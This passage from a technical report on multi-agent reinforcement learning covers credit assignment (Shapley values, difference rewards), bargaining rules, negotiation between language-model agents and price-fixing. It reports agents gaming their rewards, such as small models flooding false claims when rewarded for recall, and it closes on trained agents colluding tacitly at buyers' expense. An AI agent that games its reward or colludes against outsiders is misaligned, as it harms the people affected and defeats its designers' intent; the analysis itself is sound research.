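The Shapley value can reward a change that harms the team. Suppose A adopts a method that doubles its solo output from 4 to 8 but reduces the output of the full three-agent team from 15 to 12. If the pairs' outputs stay the same, A's Shapley value rises from 8 to 8.33, while its difference reward falls from 13 to 10. The Shapley value rises because it gives weight to A's solo output, even though A never works alone in the actual task.

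According to Ben-Gal and Tong, when a designer calculates credit by deleting agents, only the comparison with the full team is sure to preserve the team's goal. They also describe a version of the Shapley value that avoids this problem by averaging over what the absent agents might do under their current policies, instead of deleting them.

Subtracting each agent's solo output from its Shapley value gives its share of the surplus, which is 4 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. But if training includes solo runs, this subtraction brings back the incentive to idle in those runs, since each parcel that A sorts by itself lowers its credit by two thirds of a parcel.

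### An experiment with false claims

He and colleagues, who proposed the equal-budget ladder, also tested how credit affects agents that search documents for contradictions. They rewrote passages in the documentation of software projects so that each set of documents contained 20 pairs of conflicting passages. Agents based on a 4-billion-parameter model searched the passages and reported the pairs they found. The group's answer was all the distinct pairs its members reported, and a pair counted as correct only if both passages were correctly identified.

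The researchers trained the agents in groups of four for 40 steps, then tested them on 16 sets of documents not used in training. Precision is the share of reported pairs that are real contradictions, recall is the share of planted contradictions that the group finds, and F1 combines the two.

| Reward | Precision, 4 agents | Recall, 4 agents | F1, 4 agents | Precision, 8 agents | F1, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
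| Untrained | 33.3% | 6.2% | 10.5% | 33.9% | 19.5% |
| Own success | 12.2% | 5.5% | 7.7% | 9.4% | 10.2% |
| Team reward | 15.3% | 8.3% | 10.9% | 16.0% | 15.8% |
| Shapley credit | **58.4%** | **9.2%** | **15.9%** | **49.7%** | **20.1%** |

Training an agent on its own success more than doubled its F1 when it was tested alone, but groups of agents trained this way did worse than groups of untrained agents.

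If there are t contradictions to find and an agent has reported r pairs, of which h are right, its F1 is 2h/(r + t). Reporting another pair that has probability q of being right raises the expected F1 exactly when q is greater than F1/2, so an agent with a lower score can gain from less certain guesses.

Suppose each of four agents has reported two pairs, one of them right, with no overlap between agents. If there are 20 contradictions to find, each agent's own F1 is 2/22, or 0.09, so reporting another pair raises its expected score if that pair has more than about a 5% chance of being right. The group has 4 right out of 8, for an F1 of 8/28, or 0.29, so another pair needs a chance above 14% to raise the group's expected score. Reporting a pair with a 10% chance therefore raises the agent's expected score but lowers the group's.

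Agents guess more when wrong claims are not penalized. In a run that rewarded agents for their own recall, the number of claims each agent made each time rose from 0.8 to 36, while precision fell from 34% to 5%. Deducting points for wrong claims reversed this trend, but a large deduction also discouraged correct reports, because such a small model is rarely confident enough to make them.

Noise is the more likely reason the team reward failed. Claims can lower the group's score, but that doesn't explain the failure, because any claim that does so also lowers every member's team reward. In an example from He et al., each true claim adds 0.25 to the score and each false one subtracts 0.0625.

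| Agent's claims | Own success | Team reward | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: two true, one of them also found by agent 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Agent 2: the shared true claim and a false one | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Agent 3: three false | −0.1875 | 0.25 | −0.1875 |

Agent 3 made only false claims, but under the team reward it receives as much as the agents that found the contradictions. Shapley credit splits the credit for the shared finding between the two agents that found it and penalizes each agent for its own false claims.

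Shapley credit takes unusually little compute here because, once the agents have reported their pairs, a program can score the combined list of any subset of agents without rerunning them. But this calculation ignores how agents help one another during the search. The researchers partly corrected for this by passing half of each positive credit to the agents whose messages a claim cited. They also mixed in the team reward with a weight of one quarter, so the experiment did not test the Shapley value alone. In a related test where each agent could open only some of the documents, credit raised F1 after 20 steps by 3.0 points with the citation transfers and 2.5 points without them.

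The improvement was mainly in precision. Even after training with Shapley credit, four agents found fewer than two of the 20 contradictions on average. With eight agents, F1 was only 0.6 points higher than without training. When a person must check every report, the higher precision could still save a lot of work.

### Credit in other systems

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for training a planner and a set of workers. The planner divides a question into subtasks, and the workers use tools to answer them. All the agents run the same model with different instructions. Each agent's reward combines three terms: whether the final answer is correct, the agent's credit for its own contribution, and the share of its tool calls that work.

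SHARP calculates a worker's credit by hiding that worker's contribution and scoring the result again. The worker gets 1 if hiding it turns a correct answer into a wrong one, −1 if hiding it turns a wrong answer into a correct one, and 0 otherwise. The planner receives a multiple of its workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as zero. The worker's credit is a difference reward, not the Shapley value that SHARP is named after, because it compares the full team only with the team minus one worker. If two workers find the same essential fact, hiding either one changes nothing, so both get 0, whereas the Shapley value would give each half the credit.

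An 8-billion-parameter model trained with SHARP averaged 32.6 across four sets of research questions. It averaged 30.8 with MATPO, an earlier method that gives planners and workers the same reward, and 27.9 when trained as a single agent. The share of workers that harmed the result fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. SHARP's reward for working tool calls may account for part of the improvement over MATPO.

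In *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues (2026) calculate credit from Harsanyi dividends. They treated cars at a Swiss roundabout as agents that jointly predict where each will go next. They estimated the value of groups of up to three cars and calculated the dividends from these values. Cars travelling close together on similar paths had positive dividends, while cars in opposite lanes had negative ones.

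After 30 rounds of training, the prediction error was 0.00024849 with dividend-based credit, 0.00024865 with Shapley values from random orders, and 0.00024870 with equal credit. These errors differ by less than 0.1%, which is too little to matter in practice. Dividends and orders give the same Shapley value when the group values are exact, so there is no reason to expect a large difference between them, and any gap comes from how the researchers estimated those values. Dividends are probably more useful for finding out which agents work well together than for improving the reward.

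Ben-Gal and Tong provide better evidence that individual credit can help training. They put nine agents in a team, chose one answer at random to grade, and trained matching copies of an agent on different rewards. The copy trained on an estimated difference reward beat the copy trained on the team reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At one learning rate, 4 of the 10 copies trained on the team reward lost more than five points of accuracy, while none of those trained on the difference reward did. In teams of three with a trained router, individual credit gave no advantage.

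In the nine-agent test, agents rewarded only when the router chose their answer did almost as well as agents given difference rewards. But the router chose at random, so agents had no incentive to displace a teammate's better answer. The test is therefore weak evidence about systems in which agents can influence the choice.

### When contributions are hard to measure

Computing an exact Shapley value requires the value of every coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each added agent, exceeding a million at 20 agents. Difference rewards require only one extra value per agent, which is a strong reason to use them in large teams.

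A designer can estimate Shapley values by sampling the orders in which agents might join, but the estimates are noisy. A single random order credits A with anywhere from 4 to 13 parcels. With 20 random orders, which Bouchaffra and colleagues used for some of their estimates, A's credit would still typically be off by about 0.8 parcels. Random variation in the task would add to this error.

Estimating each agent's contribution can add more noise than individual credit removes. With a trained router, the exact difference reward in Ben-Gal and Tong's experiments would have had about a quarter of the team reward's noise early in training and half later. Their estimate had 1.9 times the team reward's noise early on and 15.4 times later. To correct for grading only the chosen answer, the estimate divided by the router's probability of choosing each agent, and those probabilities became very small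 as the router grew more confident. A version without this division for the teammates' answers had less noise than the team reward, but it did not improve the final results in teams of three.

Removing an agent may also put the others in a situation they never trained for. Suppose A has learned to wait for B to hand it heavy parcels. Without B, A waits forever, and A and C sort nothing. B's difference reward is then 15, even though A and C could have sorted 6 parcels if they had trained as a pair. In a system where one agent plans and another carries out the plan, removing the planner may stop the program.

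SHARP avoids rerunning the team by hiding one worker's contribution and keeping everything else as it was. But without that worker, the planner might have assigned the subtask to another, so the method can overstate how much the team needed the hidden worker. Replacing an agent's output with another output from the same agent is safer, because the other agents are more likely to have seen something similar. The resulting credit measures whether the agent did better than usual, but not whether the team needs the agent at all.

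Help that other agents can't see is especially difficult to credit. Malenfant and Richards study this in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, using two agents in a small grid world. Each agent has a locked door and earns a reward of 0.5 for opening it. If both open their doors, each receives another 1. There is only one key, so the agent that uses it first must drop it for the other. An agent sees only the squares around it, and when it finds the key, it cannot tell whether the other agent has already used it.

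All nine learning algorithms tested opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Several almost completely stopped dropping the key, including COMA, which was designed for this kind of problem and estimates how the result would have changed if an agent had acted differently. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help. When the researchers also showed agents their own previous action, a simple policy-gradient method learned to share the key, though unreliably, but the more elaborate methods they tested still failed.

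An exact difference reward would credit the first agent for dropping the key. If the second agent uses the key, the pair earns 3 in total. If the first agent keeps it, they earn 0.5, so dropping it is worth 2.5. But early in training the second agent has not learned to use the key, so dropping it usually earns nothing. Any success also comes many steps later, when the first agent may have no record of dropping the key.

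Adding a correction to the simple method made its success more consistent. The correction estimates how an agent's own behaviour affects the shared reward, and it requires recording the shared and individual rewards separately. A designer who can see the whole simulation can instead log each key drop and credit it once the other door opens.

### Overlapping contributions

When agents duplicate work, the surplus is negative and the formulas for credit rank in a different order. The two drones can each watch 10 square kilometres, but 4 of those are shared, so together they watch 16 and the pair's dividend is 16 − 20 = −4.

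| Rule | First drone | Second drone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own coverage | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Difference reward | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Shapley value | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Credit in order of joining | 10 | 6 | 16 |

When the two drones' areas overlap, their difference rewards add up to less than the team's result. If they watched exactly the same area, both would get 0. Either one could indeed leave without loss, but if both respond by leaving at the same time, nobody watches the area. The Shapley value avoids this by giving each drone half the credit. Rewarding each drone for its own coverage gives too much credit for overlap, because two drones watching the same ground receive as much as two that spread out.

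Chen and colleagues train agents one after another and reward each for what it adds to the result of those before it. For example, the first drone in a team learns to cover as much ground as it can. Its policy then stays fixed while the second learns to cover ground the first misses. These rewards always add up to the team's result. Each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem because its teammates no longer change, and computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

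When the rules of the environment are known, this method gives at least half of the best possible total reward, apart from a small estimation error. The guarantee requires that adding an agent never lowers the team's reward, that each agent adds less to a larger team, and that agents do not affect one another's movements. It would therefore not cover robots that can block each other.

The result can come close to the guaranteed half. Suppose the first drone can watch either area X, with 11 objects, or area Y, with 10, and the second can reach only X. The first drone chooses X, so the second adds nothing, and together they watch 11 objects instead of the 21 they could have watched if the first had chosen Y. Retraining the first drone after the second would correct this, since the first would then add 10 objects by watching Y and none by watching X.

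Contributions can also overlap over time. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives the example of drones that monitor traffic. Checking a road again immediately adds nothing, but the value of another check recovers as the information goes out of date. A reward based only on the current step would not account for this overlap, so the paper's method rewards each drone for what its current visit adds to the complete routes of the drones before it and to its own last m positions.

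Its policy likewise uses only its current position and those last m. If a road's value recovers at rate β, the effect of visits older than that is at most

c = e^(−β(m + 1)),

and the method achieves at least (1 − c)/(2 − c) of the best possible total, again apart from estimation error. With β = 0.5, a drone that remembers no earlier positions has a guarantee of 28%, while one that remembers three has a guarantee of 46%. Longer memory brings the guarantee closer to one half, but the number of histories that each policy must handle grows exponentially with m.

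## Sharing the gains among self-interested agents

So far, this report has assumed that a single designer sets every agent's reward. When agents serve different owners, nobody can impose a common reward, and each owner will accept a joint plan only if it expects to do better than it would without one. If the owners can pay each other and enforce their agreements, they can take whichever joint action has the highest total payoff and compensate anyone who loses by it. Deciding who pays how much is harder than choosing the action, because it depends on the disagreement point (the payoffs each side receives if they reach no agreement), and each side can try to shift that point in its favour.

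### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai's coco value, short for "cooperative/competitive", settles the payment between two players by splitting their game into two parts. In the shared part, each player receives half of the total payoff, so both want the same outcome. In the competitive part, each receives half of the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The two parts add up to the original payoffs, and the coco value solves them separately:

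value for player 1 = M/2 + D/2

value for player 2 = M/2 − D/2

M is the highest total payoff the players can reach together. D is the largest lead over player 2 that player 1 can guarantee whatever player 2 does.

The parcel sorters A and B sort 4 and 2 parcels a minute separately and 10 together. Suppose the customer pays A for all joint work, and either sorter can refuse and work alone. M is 10, and D is 2 because B can always refuse, which leaves A ahead by 4 − 2 = 2. A's value is therefore 5 + 1 = 6 and B's is 5 − 1 = 4, so the two work together and A pays B 4. Each ends up with its solo output plus half of their surplus of 4.

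In the prisoner's dilemma, neither player can guarantee a lead, so D is 0 and both receive 3. That value assumes a binding agreement.

### Longer games and more players

Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues (2013), in *Coco-Q*, extended the coco value to stochastic games, which is another name for Markov games. Their algorithm is a variant of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates Qᵢ(x, a), the return agent i can expect if the agents take joint action a in state x and follow the learned plan afterwards. When the agents move from x to x′, the estimate shifts towards

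rᵢ + γVᵢ(x′),

where rᵢ is the reward just received. In ordinary Q-learning, V(x′) is the highest Q-value available in the new state. In Coco-Q, it is agent i's coco value in a one-step game whose payoffs are the two agents' Q-values in x′. Sodomka and colleagues prove that this procedure converges.

The learned values also determine the payments. In each state, the agents take the joint action with the highest total Q-value, and agent i pays the other agent Qᵢ − Vᵢ, where Vᵢ is agent i's coco value. If that action has Q-values of 9 and 3 and the coco values are 7 and 5, agent 1 pays agent 2 two points. The algorithm needs both agents' rewards because the competitive part depends on the difference between them. However, an agent's owner may have reasons to misreport that agent's rewards.

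With three or more players, coalitions matter too. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Chen, Richley and colleagues, 2026) uses the Harsanyi–Shapley value, which equals the coco value for two players. A coalition's threat power is the lead it can guarantee when it plays the competitive game against everyone outside it. An agent's value is the average threat power of the coalitions that contain it, calculated separately for each coalition size and then averaged over the sizes.

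The table applies this to the three parcel sorters. In the middle column, no coalition can affect anyone else's output. In the last column, C can jam the belt and reduce its opponents' output by 2 parcels.

| Coalition | Threat power | Threat power if C can jam the belt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 − 2 = 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| B | 2 − 6 = −4 | 0 − 6 = −6 |
| C | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 − 8 = −8 |
| A and B | 10 − 0 = 10 | 8 − 0 = 8 |
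| A and C | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| B and C | 2 − 4 = −2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| A, B and C | 15 | 15 |
| **Values of A, B, C** | **8, 5, 2** | **7.33, 4.33, 3.33** |

Without jamming, the values equal the Shapley values. The ability to jam the belt raises C's value by two thirds, although C never uses it and the team still sorts 15 parcels.

Two methods extend this to stochastic games. HS-S evaluates each contest between a coalition and its opponents over the whole game, then combines the results. Coco-S applies the one-step formula in every state, as Coco-Q does. Chen and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same result in every two-player game, but they also give a three-player example where the results differ. HS-S is the only value that satisfies their full list of fairness conditions, while Coco-S specifies a payment at every step. In their experiments, the methods usually ranked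 the players' strength the same way, but the payments could differ substantially, especially in asymmetric games. Owners would therefore have to choose a method before they knew which one favoured them.

The number of coalitions is again the main computational burden, but in a 12-player game, sampling them greatly reduced computing time with fairly small errors.

### Payment for threats that nobody carries out

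Suppose player 1 chooses between two outcomes. In one, both players get 4. In the other, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 loses 5. Player 2 has no actions of its own and can only offer money.

The highest total is 8. Player 1 leads by 0 if it chooses (4, 4) and by 6 if it chooses (1, −5), so D is 6 and the coco value is (7, 1). Player 1 chooses (4, 4), and player 2 pays it 3. Player 2 would pay nothing if player 1 did not have the harmful option.

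The threat also changes the measured surplus. The players get the same values if they treat (1, −5) as the disagreement point, calculate a surplus of 8 − (−4) = 12 and split it equally. But player 1 prefers 4 to 1 and would have chosen (4, 4) anyway, so the surplus over what would actually have happened is 0.

A player who can threaten more harm receives more. If the harmful outcome were (1, −25), the coco value would be (17, −9). Owners who expect this rule to be used therefore have a reason to invest in ways of hurting each other and to hide their own weak points. If player 2 could make its loss of 5 look like a loss of 1, it would pay 1 instead of 3.

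The main argument for the coco value is that it follows from a few plausible conditions. One is that gaining an extra action should never make a player worse off. Suppose player 1 could only do harm, and player 2 could press a button to replace the harm with payoffs of (7, 1). Player 2 would press it, so player 1 would get 7. If extra actions never hurt, then giving player 1 the option of (4, 4) as well cannot reduce its payoff below 7.

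The condition is less plausible than it looks. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because the other driver has to swerve. Once the car has a steering wheel, the other driver can demand that they take turns. Similarly, player 2 might pay a lot to escape harm that player 1 could not avoid causing, but refuse to pay if player 1 could simply choose (4, 4).

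Defenders can reply that an agent can choose its whole policy, including a policy of carrying out its threats. An owner who can fix an agent's policy in advance and prove it to others can make such a threat credible. The objection is strongest when neither side can make such a commitment.

A simple alternative is to use an equilibrium as the disagreement point and split the gain over it equally. Each player's fallback is then its best response to the other's, so both would have reason to carry out their fallbacks if talks failed. But many games have several equilibria, and the players would have to agree on one. It is also unclear how to extend the rule to larger groups, where those outside a coalition might act together or separately. Owners could instead base the disagreement point on what happened when earlier talks failed, but this requires some talks to fail.

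The ROSE value is a more ambitious proposal. When one player can act and the other can only pay, the acting player receives the most it could earn by serving its own interests, and the other keeps the rest of the highest total payoff. The table compares the three rules when player 1 can choose between (4, 4) and a harmful outcome.

| Harmful outcome | Coco value | Equal split over an equilibrium | ROSE value |
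|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −5) | (7, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| (1, −25) | (17, −9) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| (5, −5) | (9, −1) | (9, −1) | (5, 3) |

In the last row, player 1 earns more by harming player 2, so the threat is credible. Under ROSE, player 2 compensates player 1 for the 1 point player 1 gives up by choosing (4, 4), but not for the damage player 2 avoids. When both players can act, ROSE averages their payoffs over the orders in which they might take the initiative.

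One objection to ROSE is that it can give very little to people who have already paid their costs. Suppose a baker has a loaf that will otherwise be thrown away, and a customer values it at 5. ROSE gives the baker almost nothing, whereas the coco value gives each of them 2.5. To get more under ROSE, the baker would have to agree on a price before baking, when refusing to bake would still save the cost of the ingredients.

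ROSE also resists only some threats. It ignores a player's ability to destroy another's payoff at no cost to itself, but conditional threats, such as a promise to do harm unless the other player takes a certain action, remain a problem because they are hard to tell apart from conditional offers of help. ROSE has been proved to be the only threat-resistant solution with a few other basic properties, but only for the case where one player acts. When players cannot pay each other, a game may have several ROSE outcomes, and the players must still bargain over which one to choose. Designers today would probably find it simpler to keep harmful options out of the agents' action space where possible, and to calculate the payments with and without any that remain.

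### Contracts between language-model agents

All of these rules assume known payoffs and binding agreements. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether self-interested language models can reach good agreements by themselves. In its benchmark, CT-Bench, two players called Red and Blue cross a four-by-four board. Stepping on a red square uses up a red chip, and stepping on a blue square uses up a blue one. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has 2 green chips for the start and goal squares. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip left, and a player that doesn't reach it scores nothing.

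Each player's baseline is the best score it could reach with no interaction, and the board is small enough to calculate this from the rules. A player that can cross alone in six moves keeps 10 of its 16 chips and has a baseline of 70, while one that can't cross alone has a baseline of 0.

The 80 boards fall into three groups:

- **Independent (20 boards):** both players can cross alone, so there is no surplus to gain.
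- **Mutually dependent (20 boards):** neither can cross alone, but both can if they trade. The baselines are 0 and 0, and the surplus is 140.
- **Asymmetric (40 boards):** Red can cross alone, but Blue needs at least one red chip. The baselines are 70 and 0, and the surplus is 70.

On the asymmetric boards, Wyse and colleagues check whether both players beat their baselines, because a pair can reach a high total while one player loses points. If Red gives Blue one chip and receives nothing, Red scores 65 and Blue scores 75. Their total is the maximum, 140, but Red has lost 5 points by helping.

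The main experiments used promises instead of immediate trades. A player could agree to pay for some of its partner's later moves and then refuse when the time came. The researchers added three kinds of contract, which the players negotiated before the first move:

- **Tile contract:** a program records who will pay for which squares and transfers the chips automatically. A player that can't pay scores 0.
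- **Plain-language contract:** the players also agree on squares, but the only record is their conversation. A separate model reads it at every turn and decides whether the agreement covers the move.
- **Points contract:** a player gives its partner up to 20 points if it reaches the goal itself.

Each of six models from 2025 played against copies of itself. The table shows the six-model averages for games with promises and for games with immediate chip trades. The total score covers all boards, while the baseline test covers only the asymmetric ones.

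| Contract | Promises: share of maximum total | Promises: both beat baseline | Trades: share of maximum total | Trades: both beat baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0% | 81% | 20% |
| Tile | **89%** | 6% | **84%** | 17% |
| Plain-language | 75% | 9% | 73% | 13% |
| Points | 78% | **10%** | 82% | **26%** |

Without a contract, no model in the games with promises got both players above their baselines on an asymmetric board. Llama Maverick failed to do this even though it reached 97% of the maximum total, so a designer who looked only at the total would have missed the failure.

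Tile contracts raised the total score the most, but on asymmetric boards the benefit went to Blue, the weaker player. Blue's average score rose by 68%, while Red's did not change significantly. The models often agreed to pay for equal numbers of squares, even though Red had far less to gain, so Red had reason to refuse such a deal or ask for more.

Points contracts let Blue give Red points directly in return for help, which may be why these contracts passed the baseline test most often. However, the differences between contracts on this test are small, and most models played each board only once. The limit of 20 points restricts what the players can agree to. Under the coco value, Red should finish with 105 points and Blue with 35, because Red can guarantee a lead of 70 by refusing to help, but a points contract alone cannot transfer enough points to reach that split.

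On mutually dependent boards in the games with promises, both players reached the goal 79% of the time with tile contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with plain-language contracts. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game. Each player needed two chips from the other, so most pairs still had to make further agreements. Pairs with plain-language contracts made half as many of these, and when a model declined one, it cited the existing contract 94% of the time. A vague agreement can be worse than none if the agents believe it covers more than it does.

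Information also affected the bargain. When GPT-4.1 played Red on asymmetric boards, it negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points if it could see Blue's position and chips, and 5.1 points if it could not. An owner whose agent depends on the other side has good reason to keep that dependence private.

### Agents that adjust each other's rewards

Whereas contracts change what agents receive when they act, peer incentives change what agents learn by having them reward or penalise one another during training. Most of these methods use fixed-size rewards, which stop working if the payoffs grow. In MATE, for example, cooperating agents exchange tokens worth a set amount. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a token must be worth at least 1 to make cooperation the better choice. If all payoffs become ten times larger, the token must be worth at least 10.

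*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having agents exchange differences in reward. In its method, DRIVE, an agent that did at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the sender's reward. The sender adds the lowest reply it receives to its training reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it gave from its own training reward.

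Suppose one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator, so the defector gets 5 and the cooperator averages 0. The cooperator replies with 0 − 5 = −5. The defector then trains on 5 − 5 = 0 and the cooperator on 0 + 5 = 5, so their payoffs have changed places:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does, and this stays true if all payoffs grow or shrink by the same factor.

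Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two coin-collecting games and an apple-harvesting game with 12 agents. With stable payoffs, DRIVE agents cooperated about as well as MATE agents, and both methods did best in the larger games. The researchers then made the size of the rewards rise steadily, decay, change in sudden steps or follow an irregular wave during training. DRIVE's results barely changed under the first three. Under the wave, cooperation dipped when rewards came close to zero and then recovered. Cooperation among MATE agents fell sharply in every case except the harvest game with steadily rising rewards, and they sometimes did worse than agents with no peer incentives.

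These results apply to agents that follow the protocol. If a defector doesn't send its reward, nobody replies, and it keeps its 5 while the cooperator keeps its 0. Altmann and colleagues argue that such an agent gains no stable advantage because it gives up the benefits of mutual exchange. In the one-step game, though, it gets more by defecting than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Separate owners would therefore face the same dilemma when deciding whether to train their agents with DRIVE, so someone has to enforce the protocol.

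The method also does not account for why rewards differ. Suppose one agent earns 10 and its neighbour averages 4, although neither affects the other. If only the higher earner sends its reward, it trains on 10 + (4 − 10) = 4, so it has little reason to keep earning 10. Using averages prevents a penalty for one lucky step, but agents are still penalised for lasting differences in ability. DRIVE is probably best suited to agents with similar opportunities.

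### Creating surplus and capturing it

An owner may prefer to train an agent to negotiate well. Such training can raise the agent's payoff by helping it reach deals that create surplus or by getting it a larger share of that surplus, and the two effects are easy to confuse. If a buyer would pay up to 100 for an item and the seller would accept as little as 60, any sale creates a surplus of 40, and the price only determines how they divide it. The buyer gets 30 of the surplus at a price of 70 but only 10 at a price of 90.

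Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters to bargain over products from Amazon. Its reward for a deal was

(buyer's limit − price) / |buyer's limit − seller's cost|,

which is the share of the surplus it captured. It received 0 if there was no deal and −1 if it offered more than its limit or broke the format rules. When the seller's cost was above the buyer's limit, any deal gave a negative reward, so the buyer had a reason to walk away.

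Training raised the average reward from 0.0126 to 0.7664. The next table separates the causes of this increase, using the reported deal rates and shares. It sets the surplus available in each negotiation to 1, assumes a deal was always possible, and leaves out the penalties.

| | Untrained buyer | Trained buyer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.4% | 92.0% | +18.6 points |
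| Buyer's share when there was a deal | 0.24 | 0.84 | +0.60 |
| Buyer's average gain | 0.18 | 0.77 | +0.60 |
| Seller's average gain | 0.56 | 0.15 | −0.41 |
| Total gain | 0.73 | 0.92 | +0.19 |

By this estimate, a little under a third of the buyer's improvement was new surplus, and the rest came from the seller.

Against a stronger seller, GPT-5.4, the trained buyer earned the most but did not close the most deals. Its average reward was 0.408, more than twice the 0.182 that GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer. It reached a deal in 75.0% of negotiations, up from 60.5% before training but below GPT-5.4's 91.4%. The trained buyer would therefore earn more for its owner than GPT-5.4 would, although more negotiations would end with nothing for either side.

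Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, measure the two effects separately, as the deal rate and the share of surplus. They first trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate negotiations by a stronger model. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

0.5 × valid messages + 0.5 × working commands + 0.5 × consistent offers + share of surplus.

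Imitation raised the models' share of the surplus by 15 to 40 percentage points but usually led to fewer deals. When the larger model sold to GPT-4.1, the deal rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Sellers trained this way captured between 51% and 68% of the surplus in the deals they made, so this seller earned at most about 34% of the available surplus, down from 38% before training.

Reinforcement learning then reversed both changes. Deals rose to 99.0%, and the seller's share fell back to 40.2%, close to where it started. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which is 0 both for walking away from a bad deal and for accepting one. Only closing a deal could earn anything, so the models learned to close. When no good deal existed, the smaller model accepted a losing deal as a seller against o3-mini in 6.5% of cases, up from 0.25% after imitation. Liu and colleagues penalized offers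 above the limit by a full point, and such offers fell from 10.35% of cases to 0.10%. The experiments differ in many other ways, but a penalty for deals beyond the agent's own limit is easy to add.

A hard bargainer doesn't always destroy surplus. Bergemann and colleagues also ran a tournament between five untrained models, in which o3 captured the largest share of the surplus and closed the most deals, as buyer and as seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost and then made large concessions. But when no mutually beneficial deal existed, sellers facing o3 agreed to a deal 5% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 11.5% of the time. Those deals had a negative surplus because the item was worth more to the seller than to the buyer.

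Rewarding an agent for total surplus would remove its incentive to take from the other side, but it would also give the agent no reason to care about the price, which few owners would accept. The practical choice is to train on the owner's gain, penalise deals beyond the agent's limit, and record the other side's gain wherever it is known. Negotiating over several issues leaves more room to create value than negotiating over a single price, because each side can give up what matters less to it. Neither study trained both sides at once. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the buyer at first reached a deadlock because it demanded so much that sellers kept walking away. It learned to moderate its demands against a seller that wasn't learning, which may be harder when both owners train their agents to win a larger share.

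## When the gain is taken from outsiders: collusion

Collusion is cooperation among insiders at the expense of outsiders, and its best-studied form is price fixing. Economists measure price fixing with almost the same calculation a designer would use for a surplus reward.

### Two sellers and their buyers

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to make. The price is 120 minus the total quantity they sell, so each extra unit lowers the price for both. If the sellers choose quantities q₁ and q₂, seller 1 earns

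q₁ × (120 − q₁ − q₂),

which is highest when q₁ = (120 − q₂)/2. When both sellers choose this way, each sells 40 units at a price of 40, and they earn 3,200 together. If they act as one seller, they choose the total quantity Q that maximises Q × (120 − Q). That quantity is 60, which sells at a price of 60 and earns them 3,600.

A buyer gains the difference between the most it would have paid and the actual price. The most eager buyer would have paid almost 120 and each successive buyer slightly less, so the buyers' total gain is the area of a triangle, Q²/2.

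| | Units sold | Price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 80 | 40 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| Acting as one | 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| **Change** | −20 | +20 | **+400** | **−1,400** | **−1,000** |

The sellers' surplus is 400, but the buyers lose 1,400. Buyers pay 20 more for each of the 60 units they still buy, which transfers 1,200 to the sellers. They also lose the 200 they would have gained from the 20 units they no longer buy. The sellers lose the 800 they used to earn on those 20 units, so their net gain is 400. Nobody receives the 800 and 200 lost on those units, so the total loss is 1,000.

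Honest cooperation could produce the same surplus. Suppose the sellers jointly improve the product, so that every buyer would pay about 7.3 more for it, but still compete on quantity. They then sell about 85 units at a price of about 42 and together earn 3,600, which is again a surplus of 400. This time the buyers' gain also rises by 400, to 3,600. The price rises in both cases, so a higher price does not prove collusion. Quantity is more informative here, because it rises when the product improves and falls when the sellers collude.

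If each seller can offer only 30 or 40 units, the sellers face a prisoner's dilemma:

| Quantities offered | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| 30 and 40 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,450 | 5,950 |
| 40 and 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 |

The threshold weight on the sellers' surplus is again 2, but here the sellers' failure to cooperate protects the buyers. Methods that help agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, such as sharing rewards or enforcing contracts, would help these sellers raise prices.

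### What counts as collusion

Economists distinguish explicit collusion, in which firms agree on prices, from tacit collusion, in which each firm keeps its price high because it expects its rivals to punish a cut. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) notes in a review of earlier research that antitrust law generally requires an agreement. A reward designer needs a definition of collusion based on results, because training can teach agents to harm outsiders without any agreement or intention. Agents can collude under this broader definition without breaking the law.

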